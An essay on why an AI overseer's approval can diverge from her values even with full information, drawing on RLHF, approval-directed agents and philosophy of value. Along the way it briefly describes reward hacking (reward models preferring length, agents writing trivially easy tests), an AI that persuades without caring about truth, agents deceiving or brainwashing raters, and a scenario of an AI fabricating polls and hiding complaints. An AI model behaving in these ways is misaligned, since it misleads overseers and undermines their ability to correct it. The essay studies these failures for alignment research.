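# Why an overseer's approval can diverge from the overseer's own values

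## Overseers, approval and the assumption of perfect oversight

Developers steer many AI systems by having a person judge what the system has produced or proposes to do. That person is the overseer, though a group can fill the role if it acts as one judge. The overseer's approval is a favourable verdict on an action or a plan, given at a particular time and in a particular form, such as a signature, a score out of ten or a choice between two drafts.

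Developers collect approval because it is easy to collect, but they usually want a system that serves the overseer's values, meaning the standards by which the overseer would judge their own approval right or mistaken. Philosophers dispute what determines those standards. It is less doubtful that people have them, since people approve of things and later say they were wrong to. The gap between approval and values is any difference in how the two rank options. If an overseer approves of plan A more than plan B but their values rank B higher, there is a gap, even if both plans are good.

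### Training on human choices

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is the best-known way to turn verdicts into behaviour. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, divides it into three steps. First, developers train a language model, a program that generates text, to answer users' questions. Second, they collect human preferences, typically by showing a person two answers to the same question and asking which is better, and use many such choices to train another program, the reward model, to predict what people would pick. Third, they adjust the language model until its answers score well with the reward model. *Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes the effect as making preferred answers more probable and unfavoured ones less so.

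The reward model usually rests on the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model of pairwise comparisons. It gives each answer a score r and assumes that the chance of a person picking answer 1 over answer 2 depends only on the difference between the scores:

P(1 over 2) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r₁ − r₂))

If two answers have equal scores, the formula gives each a 50% chance of being picked. A one-point lead raises the higher-scoring answer's chance to about 73%, and a two-point lead to about 88%. Training adjusts the scores to make the recorded choices as likely as possible. The formula doesn't include the raters' reasons, so the data are the same whether they picked an answer because it was true or because it flattered them.

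Lambert calls the resulting reward signal "at best a proxy objective". A proxy is a measurable quantity that stands in for what one cares about. Goodhart's law is the tendency of a proxy to stop tracking its target once people select or optimize for it. The statistical effects of selection are enough to cause this, even if nobody cheats. If a school's funding depends on exam results, for example, the school has a reason to teach to the exam, and after a few years the results are a worse measure of what pupils know than before. RLHF researchers call the corresponding problem over-optimization, and the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) covers it under the same heading as Goodhart's law.

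RLHF in fact stacks one proxy on another. The reward model stands in for people's approval, and their approval stands in for their values. The difference matters when something goes wrong, as the case of answer length shows. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), Google DeepMind's plan for preventing severe harm from very capable AI, notes that reward models tend to favour longer answers over better ones. Perhaps the raters wanted informative answers, informative answers happened to be long, and the reward model latched on to the length. Then it misread their approval. But perhaps the raters themselves, tired or unable to check the content, fell back on the rule that longer is better. Then the reward model read their approval correctly and the approval was off. Better modelling would repair the misreading. It would only copy the raters' bad habit more faithfully. (Such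 raters lack the knowledge or the energy to judge well, so the case leaves open how a fully informed rater would do.)

Developers no longer rely on RLHF alone to finish training a language model. Lambert describes it as one part of a larger process that also includes imitating example answers and reinforcement learning on tasks whose results a program can check. But somebody still has to judge the results that a program can't check.

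### Approval in place of a goal

In RLHF approval is a training signal. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, proposed in 2014 to make it the agent's whole rule of choice. His first account, which survives as Arbital's *Approval directed agents*, has an overseer called Hugh and an agent called Arthur. For each action open to him, Arthur estimates the rating that Hugh would give it if he considered it at length, and then takes the action with the highest expected rating. About a year later, in the post that became Arbital's *Abstract approval-direction*, Christiano put the rule as a formula. The agent picks the action a that maximizes

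V(a) = the extent to which the human operator would consider a a good action "upon reflection".

He left open how much reflection and what kind. A few hours at a desk is one possibility, and others are far stranger.

Arthur works from a prediction of Hugh's rating, so Hugh does not have to be present and can oversee many agents at once. Arthur can also predict the rating Hugh would give if he had assistants, computers and more time than he can actually spare. The drawback is that Arthur acts only on what looks good to both of them. In chess, he makes the moves that Hugh thinks are good, which may not be the moves that win.

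The usual alternative to an approval-directed agent is a machine that pursues a goal its designers have written down. Christiano objects to this mostly because the designers' mistakes could persist. A machine with a slightly wrong goal might never correct it on its own. The same is true of a bad decision rule or bad starting assumptions about how likely things are. The designers would lock these errors in, and they could be hard to fix in a very capable machine. An approval-directed agent commits its designers to much less. In an unforeseen situation, it does what the overseer would most approve of, which can include changing its own design or replacing its way of reasoning. It also shuts down if the overseer would rate shutting down highly, even if it expects to be more useful running. Christiano added that judging one action takes far less knowledge than judging a whole future.

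He also claimed the design seems to "fail gracefully". Suppose Hugh is apathetic and only glances at each proposal. Arthur, guided by careless ratings, would do careless work, and people would soon notice unless Hugh had deliberately approved of actions that concealed it. An agent with a badly specified goal would instead work against its users and hide the problem from them.

This is persuasive as a comparison with wrong goals, but it depends heavily on apathy being the overseer's mistake. Apathy makes ratings vague without biasing them in any one direction, and sloppy work is easy to spot. An overseer who confidently held a mistaken view would get an agent that carried it out competently, and she might notice nothing, because she would inspect the result with the same judgement that approved the plan. Christiano saw a version of this problem. He wrote that Hugh might rate some actions highly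 because he does not understand them, and that an agent that maximizes Hugh's approval might find and take those actions. His remedy was to put the agent's internal steps under Hugh's approval as well, so that no part of it would search for errors in the ratings. Even if that works, the errors remain, and the agent can still act on them. The claim that an agent fails gracefully describes its behaviour when its overseer's approval is bad, and gives no assurance that the approval is good.

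Steven Byrnes (2026) revisits the approval idea in *“Act-based approval-directed agents”, for IDA skeptics* and separates it from the training scheme that Christiano built around it. That scheme, iterated distillation and amplification (IDA), roughly builds up a training signal for hard questions out of answers to easier ones. "Act-based" was Christiano's label on Arbital for agents that serve their users' short-term preferences about what to do next. Byrnes, who works on the safety of hypothetical AI systems that resemble the human brain, does not think IDA would work very well, but he thinks the approval idea may still have some merit.

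Byrnes keeps a point about where the evaluation happens, which he takes from a 2018 discussion by Abram Demski. If an agent tries to bring about a high rating from a human, deceiving or brainwashing the human would work. If the agent instead submits each plan to the human as he is now, he will reject the plan to brainwash him. Byrnes compares this to pride. Alex admires Hugh, who prizes honesty. Alex could impress Hugh by tricking him into believing that Alex is honest. But when Alex thinks of the plan, he imagines Hugh being appalled by it, so he drops it.

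Byrnes identifies two obstacles to building this. No person could inspect the billions of plans that a working AI would consider, so the AI needs a learned stand-in for the overseer, and the stand-in may diverge from the original. The overseer's knowledge also limits what he can judge, because nobody can rate a plan full of concepts he has never met. Byrnes says he has no plan for safe AI. A commenter on the post raised a deeper worry, that no feedback loop corrects the imagined approval if it diverges from what is actually good. This would be true even if the stand-in copied the overseer perfectly. Demski's arrangement stops the agent from tampering with the judge but does not improve the judge's verdicts.

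Byrnes himself gives some evidence that they can be unsound. In *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives*, from July 2026, he considers an AI whose only goal is for people to be pleased with its answer in the short term, and asks what happens if they request a plan for making AI safe. He argues that it would try to please and convince them, with no particular care for being correct. People do fall for incorrect plans of this kind, he says, or specialists would not disagree with one another all the time. No scheming AI misled those specialists. They are imperfectly informed, but they read one another's arguments without time pressure, and some of them must be approving of plans that would fail.

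### Perfect oversight

The two standard explanations for a bad approval are ignorance and manipulation. To rule out both for the sake of argument, we assume perfect oversight, meaning that the overseer knows everything the AI knows about a plan and nobody manipulates her.

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* describes a principle called informed oversight. Under this principle, people could rule out misalignment, meaning harm that an AI system knowingly causes against its developers' intent, if they a) knew everything the AI "knew" when it produced an output and b) always endorsed outputs correctly. Assuming perfect oversight grants a) in full, including things the AI could not put into words, such as habits left by its training, which resemble a person's unconscious biases. It does not make the overseer omniscient. If an AI designs a new compound without knowing that it is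 destructive, the overseer won't know either. The assumption leaves open whether an overseer who meets a) would therefore meet b).

Real overseers fall far short of this. *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) studied people who checked factual claims in AI outputs, a task it describes as already challenging for humans. An AI assistant made the checkers more accurate, but they relied on it too much when it displayed its explanation, label and confidence. Their trust was more appropriate when it showed only search results and evidence. The checkers did not have the facts, so they did not meet the knowledge requirement of perfect oversight.

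Work that builds on Christiano's proposal also departs from the assumption of perfect oversight. In *MONA*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) trained agents on an evaluator's forward-looking approval of each step and excluded the step's later results from its reward. In one task, a language model wrote tests for a program and then the program itself, and the evaluator scored the tests for correctness but not for coverage. Ordinary reinforcement learning produced correct but trivially easy tests and poor programs; training on approval step by step avoided this. The method worked around an evaluator's blind spot, but this does not show that an evaluator without blind spots would approve of the right things. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (2026) comes close to this remaining difficulty in discussing systems that slowly shift their users' preferences. It argues that the method suits such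 cases, but that the core difficulty is constructing an approval signal that captures "genuine user value" instead of engagement.

Perfect oversight is far from the facts, but it is worth assuming because much safety research tries to move overseers towards it. For example, *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* describes debate, in which an AI argues against a copy of itself while a person judges, and each copy tries to show the judge where the other has gone wrong. The hope is that each copy will expose whatever the other would hide. Monitoring and honest reporting serve the same end. As sources of information, these methods could at most produce an overseer who knows what the AI knows and whom nobody has misled. If that overseer's approval still diverges from their values, better monitoring and more honest reports cannot close the gap, and something else has to. Otherwise,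 oversight is fundamentally a problem of information and honesty, and researchers can focus on those.

The assumption of perfect oversight also makes evidence harder to find. When an evaluator in an experiment approves of a bad output, the simplest explanation is usually that she did not know something, so the experiment provides little evidence about an overseer who knows everything.

### The riverside

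For example, a town official might have to approve a plan for redeveloping a riverside with old wharves, a working boatyard, some allotments and a road that floods. An AI system has drafted many plans, and she can approve only one. They differ in such things as whether housing or a park goes along the water, and whether the boatyard stays or moves downstream.

Google DeepMind's plan includes a scenario that looks similar. An AI helps to design a new city, settles on one layout for every neighbourhood, persuades the planners to adopt it, fabricates polls in its favour and hides the complaints. The planners' approval is worth little because the AI deceived them. None of this happens in the riverside case. The official can see every forecast the AI has made, its doubts about the forecasts and its reasons for each line of each drawing. She can ask anything and get a straight answer, and nobody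 pressures her.

She reads for as long as the job allows, compares the plans and signs one of them. Because she is choosing from so many, any error in her approval also affects which plan she picks. Her approval could still diverge from her values in four ways. She may misjudge what a plan will lead to, or what living with the result will be like, even with every forecast in front of her. Her preference between two plans may depend on how or when someone asks her. She may not know how much the boatyard matters compared with forty new homes, and perhaps no further fact about either would settle it for her. And she may approve a plan today that she would reject after thinking it through.

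## How approving of a plan differs from valuing what it brings about

If the riverside official can sign the wrong plan, her values must be distinct from her approval. Someone might deny this and hold that her values are simply whatever she approves of when nobody has kept anything from her. Under perfect oversight, there could then be no gap between what she approves and what she values. Much technical work comes close to taking this view for granted. Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, read 94 papers on aligning AI with human values and found that most never define values and use preferences as a stand-in.

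The argument for keeping the two apart has three premises:

1. Approval is a response to a plan as a person understands it at one time.
2. Values are standards to which the person holds that response answerable.
3. A person can judge a past approval mistaken without having lacked any fact when she gave it.

If all three are true, approval and values can come apart even when the overseer has all the information.

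### The premises at the riverside

The official knows everything the AI knows about the plan, but she may not give each fact its proper weight when she signs. On the Thursday she signs, she thinks of it as the plan that stops the road flooding. On another morning, with the same facts, she might have thought of it as the plan that moves the boatyard. Developers collect her approval as a signature or a score given on a particular date. "Approval" could also reasonably mean a lasting attitude, which is whatever she would say whenever anyone asked, but developers would have to infer that from what they collected.

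If a colleague asks why she signed, she will cite the dry road and the new homes as reasons the plan deserved her signature. If the colleague showed that the plan would deliver neither, she would take it as a criticism of her decision. This is what it means to hold an approval answerable to a standard. But if she picks green benches over grey ones, she may think the choice doesn't matter, and then she can't get it wrong. So the second premise is true only of the parts of a plan that she thinks matter, which are the parts worth worrying about.

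The third premise is the contentious one. Suppose she rereads the file a week after signing, before anyone has moved a stone. It contains nothing new. She knew that the boatyard would go downstream and how many people worked there. But she now thinks that she let a handsome drawing of a promenade settle the matter, and she says she was wrong. (The timing is important. If she had waited until the promenade was there to walk along, she might have learned what it was like, and then her complaint would be about a missing fact.)

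One could reply, perhaps rightly, that she did lack a fact, namely how much she cared about the boatyard. Anyone who counts this as a fact has to reject the premise as worded. But they also grant that there was a truth about what she cared about and that her signature did not match it, which is what the argument was meant to show.

A better reply is that her values changed. The promenade mattered more to her on Thursday, the boatyard mattered more a week later, and each verdict was right by her standards at the time. Nothing in the story so far rules this out, but her history might. If she had defended the boatyard for years, and said on the Wednesday that she wanted working boats on the river, then Thursday's verdict looks like a lapse. The second verdict could also be the mistaken one. So the three premises show only that a fully informed person can coherently think "I approved of it, and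 by my own standards I shouldn't have". Whether that thought is ever true depends on particular cases, and the most direct evidence is verdicts that people overturn on reflection.

### Acts, outcomes and the wrong kind of reason

The official approves of an act, which is the town carrying out this plan. Much of what she values is an outcome, such as a road that stays dry. Suppose two plans would leave the same riverside, but in one the town buys the boatyard's land at an agreed price and in the other it forces the owner out. She may approve of the purchase and refuse the eviction, so her verdicts don't rank the riversides.

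People also value things other than outcomes, so the division isn't clean. In *The Strike of the Demon*, Rabinowicz and Rønnow-Rasmussen (2004) allow that states of affairs, objects and persons can all have value, and that one object can call for several responses, such as when a piece of antique porcelain deserves both admiration and care. The official can value fair dealing as well as dry roads, but she gives a single yes or no that covers both, and nobody can tell from it how she judged each one.

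An overseer can also have reasons to approve of a plan that have nothing to do with its merits. Philosophers call this the problem of the wrong kind of reason, and it arose as an objection to the fitting-attitude analysis of value. On that analysis, to be valuable is to be a fitting object of a favourable attitude. A. C. Ewing, who defended the analysis in 1947, listed approval among those attitudes. If "fitting" just means that there are reasons for the attitude, then good reasons to approve of a plan would make the plan good, even if those reasons have nothing to do with its merits.

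Rabinowicz and Rønnow-Rasmussen show that you can have a reason to favor something that has no value. They take a case from Roger Crisp, in which a demon will inflict severe pain on you unless you prefer a certain saucer of mud. You have an excellent reason to prefer the mud, even though it is worthless. In their own variation, the demon demands that you admire him. His threat gives you a reason to do so but doesn't make him admirable.

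The official might sign a modest plan for the riverside even if she thinks another plan is better. She might do so because approving it would set a precedent for refusing towers elsewhere, or to spare a colleague who spent two years on it and would be humiliated by a refusal. Nobody has deceived or pressured her, so even perfect oversight would not remove these reasons. She need not be making a mistake, either. If the precedent matters more to her than the difference between the plans, signing is the right choice by her own values, but her signature is misleading evidence of which plan she thinks is better. An AI that learned from it would learn that modest plans are better, and might keep drawing them where no precedent was at stake.

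A promising way to filter out such reasons is to use Derek Parfit's distinction between reasons that come from facts about the object of an attitude and reasons that come from facts about having the attitude. But Rabinowicz and Rønnow-Rasmussen point out that every fact about the attitude has a corresponding fact about the object. If approving of the plan would spare the colleague, then the plan has the property that approving of it would spare him. One could dismiss such properties as artificial, but that would not exclude the demon's readiness to punish, which is as real as any of the demon's other properties.

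Idealizing the situation doesn't work either. Suppose we count only the reasons people would have if nobody threatened them. The demon could offer a reward instead. Excluding rewards too would still leave some cases. A person may believe that only pleasure is valuable and also know that people who pursue nothing else get less pleasure. She then has reason to care about knowledge for its own sake, though she thinks it has no such value and nobody is threatening or bribing her.

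Parfit and Allan Gibbard give a more radical answer. They argue that the demon gives you a reason to *want* to prefer the mud, or to try to prefer it, but no reason to prefer it. Rabinowicz and Rønnow-Rasmussen reply that the reward depends on the preference itself, and that useful effects can be reasons for attitudes just as they can for actions. Even if Parfit and Gibbard are right about attitudes, their answer doesn't help with the approvals that developers collect, because signing a form or clicking on a score is an action, and sparing a colleague is plainly a reason to do it.

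In the proposal they find most attractive, the right kind of reason both justifies the attitude and appears within it as its ground. The official approves of the plan *for* keeping the road dry, even if she signs it to spare her colleague. They conclude that the proposal works in most cases but fails in some special ones, and they doubt that the problem has a general solution. Still, the proposal suggests asking overseers for their grounds as well as their verdicts. The usual choice between two answers doesn't record grounds, and, as Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale (2026) observe in *What Do People Actually Want From AI?*, it gives the person no way to separate her own preference from her view of the public good.

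### Wanting and valuing

An overseer can also approve a plan because she wants something she doesn't value. The classic discussions of such desires concern free will. *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person* (Frankfurt, 1971) distinguishes desires from desires about desires. Frankfurt's unwilling addict wants the drug but also wants not to be moved by that craving. *Frankfurt's Theory*, a set of university teaching notes, explains the freedom Frankfurt had in mind as the freedom to want what one wants to want.

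Watson (1975), in *Free Agency*, distinguished wanting a thing from thinking it good. In his example, a squash player who is losing badly wants to smash his opponent in the face with the racquet. He sees no value at all in the injury, not even a small value that other considerations outweigh. Watson thought such cases were perhaps rare, and that people more commonly value what they want but want it out of proportion to its value. He added that the content of a want doesn't show whether it expresses a value, because the difference lies in its source. The official's signature doesn't show whether she wants the promenade because she thinks a town should have somewhere to stroll or because a man who was rude to her opposes it.

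This shows less about approval than it might seem to, because for Watson, to value something is to judge it good, and an honest approval is also a judgement that something is good. If the official signs only what she sincerely thinks best, she isn't like the squash player. Her judgement may still be wrong, either because desire has swayed it or for some other reason. David Lewis's *Dispositional Theories of Value* (1989) allows for both. It defines values as exactly those things that we would tend to value under ideal conditions. What the official sincerely values on Thursday may therefore not be a value, because conditions that day may not have been ideal. Lewis saw that the definition raises further questions, including which conditions are ideal and who "we" are.

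### Four accounts of what fixes a person's values

Whether the official was wrong about the boatyard depends on what makes something one of her values. On the simplest account, her values are whatever she is now inclined to favour. Ralph Barton Perry, whom Watson cites as an opponent, held a view of this sort, on which anything that interests someone has value for that reason. Her approval then diverges from her values only through occasional slips. If she would sign the promenade plan on nine days out of ten, it is the better plan by her values, and refusing it on the tenth day is a mistake. Asking her many times would remove nearly all of the divergence. But on this account a consistent habit could never be a mistake, however much she regretted it, because her regret would just be one more inclination to count.

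One can instead identify her values with the stable principles she uses to plan and to criticize herself over the years. On this account, even a consistent habit of approval can be wrong. If she has long held that the town should keep a working river, but a pretty drawing always charms her into approving a plan that would end it, her approval is mistaken every time. The weakness of this account is that principles seldom come with weights. She may be committed both to the working river and to housing people on the waiting list, and these commitments may not settle whether the boatyard matters more than forty homes. In such cases, her approval can't diverge from her values, because they don't rank the options.

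Lewis's definition is one of several that appeal to idealized attitudes, meaning what a person would favour under better conditions. The gap between approving and valuing is the difference between her actual verdict and the one she would reach under those conditions, so its size depends on what counts as better. In 1930 C. D. Broad suggested that calling something "good" might mean that it would be fitting for any mind with an adequate idea of its non-ethical characteristics to desire it. An official under perfect oversight nearly has such an idea of the plan, so if that were enough, hardly any gap would remain. But Broad wrote of what it would be *fitting* for such a mind to desire, and a well-informed mind might desire something else. A theory that relies on a fully informed adviser therefore needs an account of what, besides information, makes the adviser worth listening to.

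Finally, some things may be good whatever anyone's attitude to them, with pleasure, knowledge and justice as common candidates. If so, when the overseer's approval diverges from what is good, she has made an ordinary mistake, and no improvement in the conditions she judges under is guaranteed to prevent it. Her approval has still diverged from her own values if she holds her decisions to the standard of what is good for the town, and not to her own leanings. In practice, though, nobody can find out what is good without relying on somebody's judgement.

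On all four accounts, a single approval can be wrong. The accounts differ on whether a settled pattern of approvals can also be wrong, and a model learns that pattern in training.

### What could show an approval to be wrong?

A sceptic can raise that last difficulty against every account except the most minimal one. The sceptic can argue that when the official says she made a mistake, she is giving another verdict, and that her years of support for the boatyard are a series of earlier verdicts. The sceptic can then ask what standard, other than approval, could show an approval to be wrong.

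A natural response is to study everything she does and infer from it both what she is after and where she falls short. Inverse reinforcement learning attempts the first half of this, by working out a person's goals from her behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved that behaviour alone can't settle the matter. They describe a person with two components. The reward function R gives a score to each action in each situation, and represents what she wants. The planner p turns the reward function into behaviour, and contains all her skill and all her biases. Her behaviour in every possible situation is her policy, π. A pair of planner and reward function fits her if

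p(R) = π

Even if an observer knows the policy π completely, every reward function is still possible, because for any reward function R, one can define a planner that ignores R and outputs π.

The same thing happens with less contrived planners. Suppose the official scores each plan by adding up points for what it contains, and the boatyard always appears in an appendix, which she reads last.

| | Worth of the homes | Worth of the boatyard | How she counts the boatyard | Points she acts on |
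|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading A | 3 | 2.5 | in full | 3 against 2.5 |
| Reading B | 3 | 5 | at half its worth | 3 against 2.5 |

She chooses the homes on both readings. As long as she treats the boatyard the same way every time, no other choice between plans will show which reading is true, because both readings always give the same totals. But an AI that served her values would build the homes if A were true and keep the boatyard if B were true.

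Choosing the simplest of these readings may not lead to a sensible one. Armstrong and Mindermann measured simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes a pair, and found that absurd pairs are among the simplest. In one, the person wants nothing and just behaves as she does. In another, she gets a reward of 1 for whatever she actually does and 0 for anything else, so she is never wrong. In a third, that reward is reversed and she always picks the worst action. Any sensible pair (p, R) also has a counterpart (−p, −R), about equally simple, in which she has the opposite values and consistently acts against them. A sensible pair is probably more complex than the absurd ones, since it has to specify each of her biases and its strength, but they argue for this informally and call it a conjecture. The results also assume a "reasonable" programming language, a term nobody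 has defined precisely.

False beliefs create a similar ambiguity. In an example from *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values* (2025), a man's behaviour could mean that he wants anchovies, or that he wants tuna and wrongly believes the can contains it. Perfect oversight would resolve this ambiguity because the man would know what was in the can, but it wouldn't resolve the boatyard case, where the official has no false belief under either interpretation.

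The result counts against the sceptic's view as much as anyone else's, even though it may seem to favour her. Her view that approvals can't be wrong corresponds to the pair in which the person gets a reward for whatever they do. That pair fits the behaviour perfectly, but so does the pair in which the person is wrong every time. The sceptic therefore can't claim that she is only reading the evidence while everyone else brings in outside standards, because choosing the first pair over the second is also an assumption.

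### Replies to the sceptic

Armstrong and Mindermann call assumptions of this type normative assumptions, meaning beliefs about which reward functions are likely and what counts as roughly rational behaviour. People constantly judge what others want and when others are being irrational, and they often agree with each other. Since the theorem also applies to human observers, they must share normative assumptions that they didn't get from observation alone.

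RLHF already makes an assumption about raters' errors. The Bradley–Terry formula treats them as random, with no consistent bias beyond what the scores reflect. If the official halves the boatyard every time, a reward model trained on her choices will therefore score her bias as a preference, as in reading A.

*Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) illustrates that what one can infer about a person's preferences depends heavily on what one assumes about how she chooses. If one assumes only that she learns to act about as well as the best fixed strategy would have done, one can infer her preferred action in each situation but generally nothing about how she ranks the other actions. If one assumes instead that she is Boltzmann-rational, which extends the idea of random error to choices among many actions, one can bound how far the inferred rewards are from the true ones. But the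 paper acknowledges that this stronger assumption doesn't capture the limited rationality of real people.

*The Specification Trap* (2025) objects to the whole approach. It argues that no amount of data about what people chose can reveal what they ought to choose, and that a modelling assumption, such as that values form a utility function, is a moral commitment in disguise. It is right that this is a commitment. But every way of reading values from behaviour involves one, including the way people read their friends, so the useful question is which commitments are reasonable. (The paper does argue that the one about utility functions is false.)

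An observer could also try to learn what a person values by looking at how their brain reaches a decision. Armstrong and Mindermann give the example of Alice, who is playing poker against Bob and calls with a very strong hand. She may want the money and think, based on the cards, that she will probably win. Or she may want Bob's affection, hope to flatter him by losing, and infer from his confident play that he holds the one hand that beats hers. Different steps lead to the same action, so someone who could read those steps might be able to tell which she wants. But they would need to know what each step represents, and working that out for a human brain is itself a hard problem.

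The most obvious reply is to ask her. People have opinions about their own mistakes, and the official has one about the promenade. Armstrong and Mindermann warn against simply accepting such opinions. People's assessments of their own values vary with the order of the questions, some people change their minds about what is rational when they hear an argument, and most have blind spots about their own biases. Survey answers may sometimes express no preference at all. Her testimony is also part of her behaviour, so the theorem covers it, and under some planner she misreports every error. Her testimony is therefore fallible but not worthless, and it is hard to see how anyone could dismiss it entirely and still trust her signature, which comes from the same person reading the same file.

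Suppose the official says that she usually doesn't read appendices carefully. The AI moves the boatyard to the first page, changes nothing else, and she now keeps the boatyard. Reading B predicts this if the appendix was the cause. Her change of mind is evidence that she had been undervaluing the boatyard, if we assume that she doesn't value boatyards more when they appear on page one. That assumption is normative but very weak. She would accept it, and so would almost anyone, because page numbers aren't something people care about in a riverside.

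## Misjudged consequences when nothing is hidden

An official who knows exactly how much the boatyard matters to her can still sign the wrong plan, because she can be wrong about what the plan will do. Perfect oversight gives her "all the information", but people mean different things by that phrase, and even under broad definitions she can still misjudge some consequences.

### Three meanings of "perfectly informed"

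In the weakest sense, "nothing is hidden" means that nobody conceals anything from the overseer. The official can open every file, and the AI answers every question honestly. This gives her access to the facts, even if she reads none of the files.

A stronger meaning of "nothing is hidden" is that the overseer knows everything the AI knows about the plan. This is shared knowledge. Perfect oversight consists of shared knowledge and the absence of manipulation. The strongest meaning is complete knowledge, which no oversight scheme could supply because the overseer would have to know every fact, including facts about the future that the AI can't predict.

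An official who only has access to the facts can easily fail to work out what they imply. Suppose that, according to page 40 of the file, the road floods when the river reaches three metres at the bridge. According to page 900, the new quay narrows the channel and raises high water by 30 centimetres. The road will therefore flood whenever the river would otherwise have reached 2.7 metres, which happens most winters. The official has read both pages and still thinks the plan keeps the road dry. If the AI has drawn the right conclusion, shared knowledge gives it to her too; otherwise they both miss it. Complete knowledge would remove the problem because it includes everything the facts imply.

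Two other mistakes are harder to remove. The overseer may know how large a risk is but still give it too much or too little weight, and she may misjudge how a result will matter to her once she lives with it.

| Can it still happen? | Nothing concealed | Shared knowledge | Complete knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing what known facts imply | Yes | Only where the AI has missed it too | No |
| Misweighing a known risk | Yes | Yes | No, as no risks are left |
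| Misjudging how a result will matter once lived with | Yes | Yes | Perhaps |
| Bad luck | Yes | Yes | No |

### Misjudgment and bad luck

Bad luck is in the table because people often confuse it with misjudgment. Suppose the official has to protect the road. Raising it would certainly save the town £5 million in flood damage. A barrier across the river would save £10 million with a probability of 90%, but there is a 10% chance that it jams and makes a flood worse, at a cost of £20 million. If she cares about the average result, the barrier is better (in millions of pounds):

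0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 20 = 7

She approves the barrier, and it jams. The town is furious, but her approval was right given what anyone knew when she signed.

Now suppose the barrier has only a 1% chance of jamming, but a jam would flood the hospital and half the town, at a cost of £800 million:

0.99 × 10 − 0.01 × 800 = 1.9

The barrier is a worse choice than raising the road. If the overseer approves it because a 1% chance of failure feels like nothing, she has misjudged it, and 99 times out of 100 she will never find out, because the barrier will work and everyone will congratulate her.

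(She might reject averages on principle, for example because she won't gamble with public money. Then even the first barrier could be wrong by her values. She misweighs a risk only if she fails to weigh it as she herself thinks she should.)

In deciding what counts as a gap between approval and values, it is more useful to treat her values as ranking plans by their prospects when she signs, given what she and the AI know, than by how they turn out. If her values ranked plans by outcome, every unlucky decision would be a gap, and only complete knowledge could close it. When plans are ranked by prospects, the jammed barrier in the first example is not a gap. The neglected 1% in the second is a serious one, and shared knowledge doesn't close it, because she can know the figure without taking it seriously.

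### Living with the result

Psychologists use the term affective forecasting for predicting how one will feel in the future. For *Does Living in California Make People Happy?* (1998), Schkade and Kahneman surveyed nearly 2,000 students in the Midwest and southern California. Some students rated their own satisfaction with life, and others guessed how satisfied a student like themselves would be in one of the two regions. Students in the two regions were about equally satisfied, but those who were guessing expected the Californians to be more satisfied. Schkade and Kahneman argue that people who compare two places think about what differs between them, such as the weather, and so exaggerate how much those differences matter in a life that is mostly about other things.

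The students could make this mistake even if they were right about the weather, and the official could make the same mistake about the promenade. She thinks about the promenade constantly while she compares the plans because it is the most visible difference between them, but the people who live there will usually be thinking about something else.

Shared knowledge could help because, if the AI knows how residents of other redeveloped riversides came to feel, the overseer knows it too. But she might not make much use of it. In *The Surprising Power of Neighborly Advice*, Gilbert, Killingsworth and colleagues (2009) asked students to predict how much they would enjoy a five-minute speed date and, in a second experiment, how they would feel about another student's evaluation of them. Students predicted more accurately when they knew only how someone else had reacted than when they had information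 about the event itself, yet they believed that information about the event would serve them better. The samples were small, with 25 students in the first experiment and 88 in the second.

Neither study meets the knowledge requirement of perfect oversight. The students who guessed about California didn't have the satisfaction ratings from the two regions, and Gilbert and colleagues deliberately gave each student only part of the relevant information. So the studies can't show how well people would predict if they had all the relevant information. They suggest that an official with the whole file might still rely on the wrong part of it, studying the drawings of the promenade instead of reading what people in other towns said about theirs.

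If she knew everything, she would know that she will stop noticing the promenade after a month. Really taking this in would correct her forecast, but it would not tell her what to do if living by the promenade would change what she cares about.

### Two boxes and a diamond

In the Arbital post that gives the formula for approval-direction, Christiano argues that an overseer needs to know everything the AI knows, "and nothing more", to judge one action well enough to guide it. He contrasts this with judging a whole future, which could span billions of years and be as strange to us as our world would be to the first farmers. To say how good that future was, we would probably have to become much wiser and settle every open question about what we value.

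In his example, an AI chooses between two boxes, one of which contains a diamond. We could find out which if we thought long enough. But to get the AI to choose well, we only have to work out which box is more likely to hold the diamond, given the AI's evidence and the time it has to think.

Some numbers make it easier to see why this works. Suppose the AI's evidence makes it 70% likely that the diamond is in box A, and the overseer rates each box by how likely she thinks it is to hold the diamond. If she has worse evidence and gives A only 40%, an AI that acts on her ratings will choose B, against its own better evidence. If she has the same evidence as the AI, she rates A at 0.7 and the AI chooses A. Now suppose she has looked inside the boxes, so that she would rate the right one 1 and the other 0. The AI doesn't know which is which, so the rating it expects her to give A is

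0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 0 = 0.7

and it chooses A, exactly as before. An overseer who knows less than the AI can make it choose worse, but one who knows more makes no difference to the choice, unless she tells the AI what she knows.

If this is right, people could do the necessary thinking in the real world, with help from AI systems, and developers could use the resulting judgements as training data. Nobody would have to imagine what a person would think after a thousand years of reflection. But the reflection would have to be short, perhaps a week of work with AI assistants, and Christiano called it "a big open question" whether that would leave a person informed enough.

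The argument works well when facts are uncertain. It also explains why bad luck is no objection to an approval, since neither the AI nor the overseer could have done better with the evidence they had. But it requires the overseer to think for at least as long as the AI and use at least as much evidence. An official who ignores a 1% risk fails this condition, because she has the evidence but doesn't use it. An AI that chooses whatever she would rate highest will predict that she ignores the risk, and will therefore choose the barrier that could cost £800 million, even if it calculates that the road is better.

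The argument is also weaker when the question is about value. Suppose both boxes are open, one containing forty homes and the other the boatyard, and there is nothing more to learn about either. Someone defending Christiano could say that the hidden diamond is now the verdict the official would reach on reflection. Perhaps the AI thinks it 60% likely that she would favour the boatyard after enough thought. If she agrees with that estimate, she will approve of keeping the boatyard, and the arithmetic works as before.

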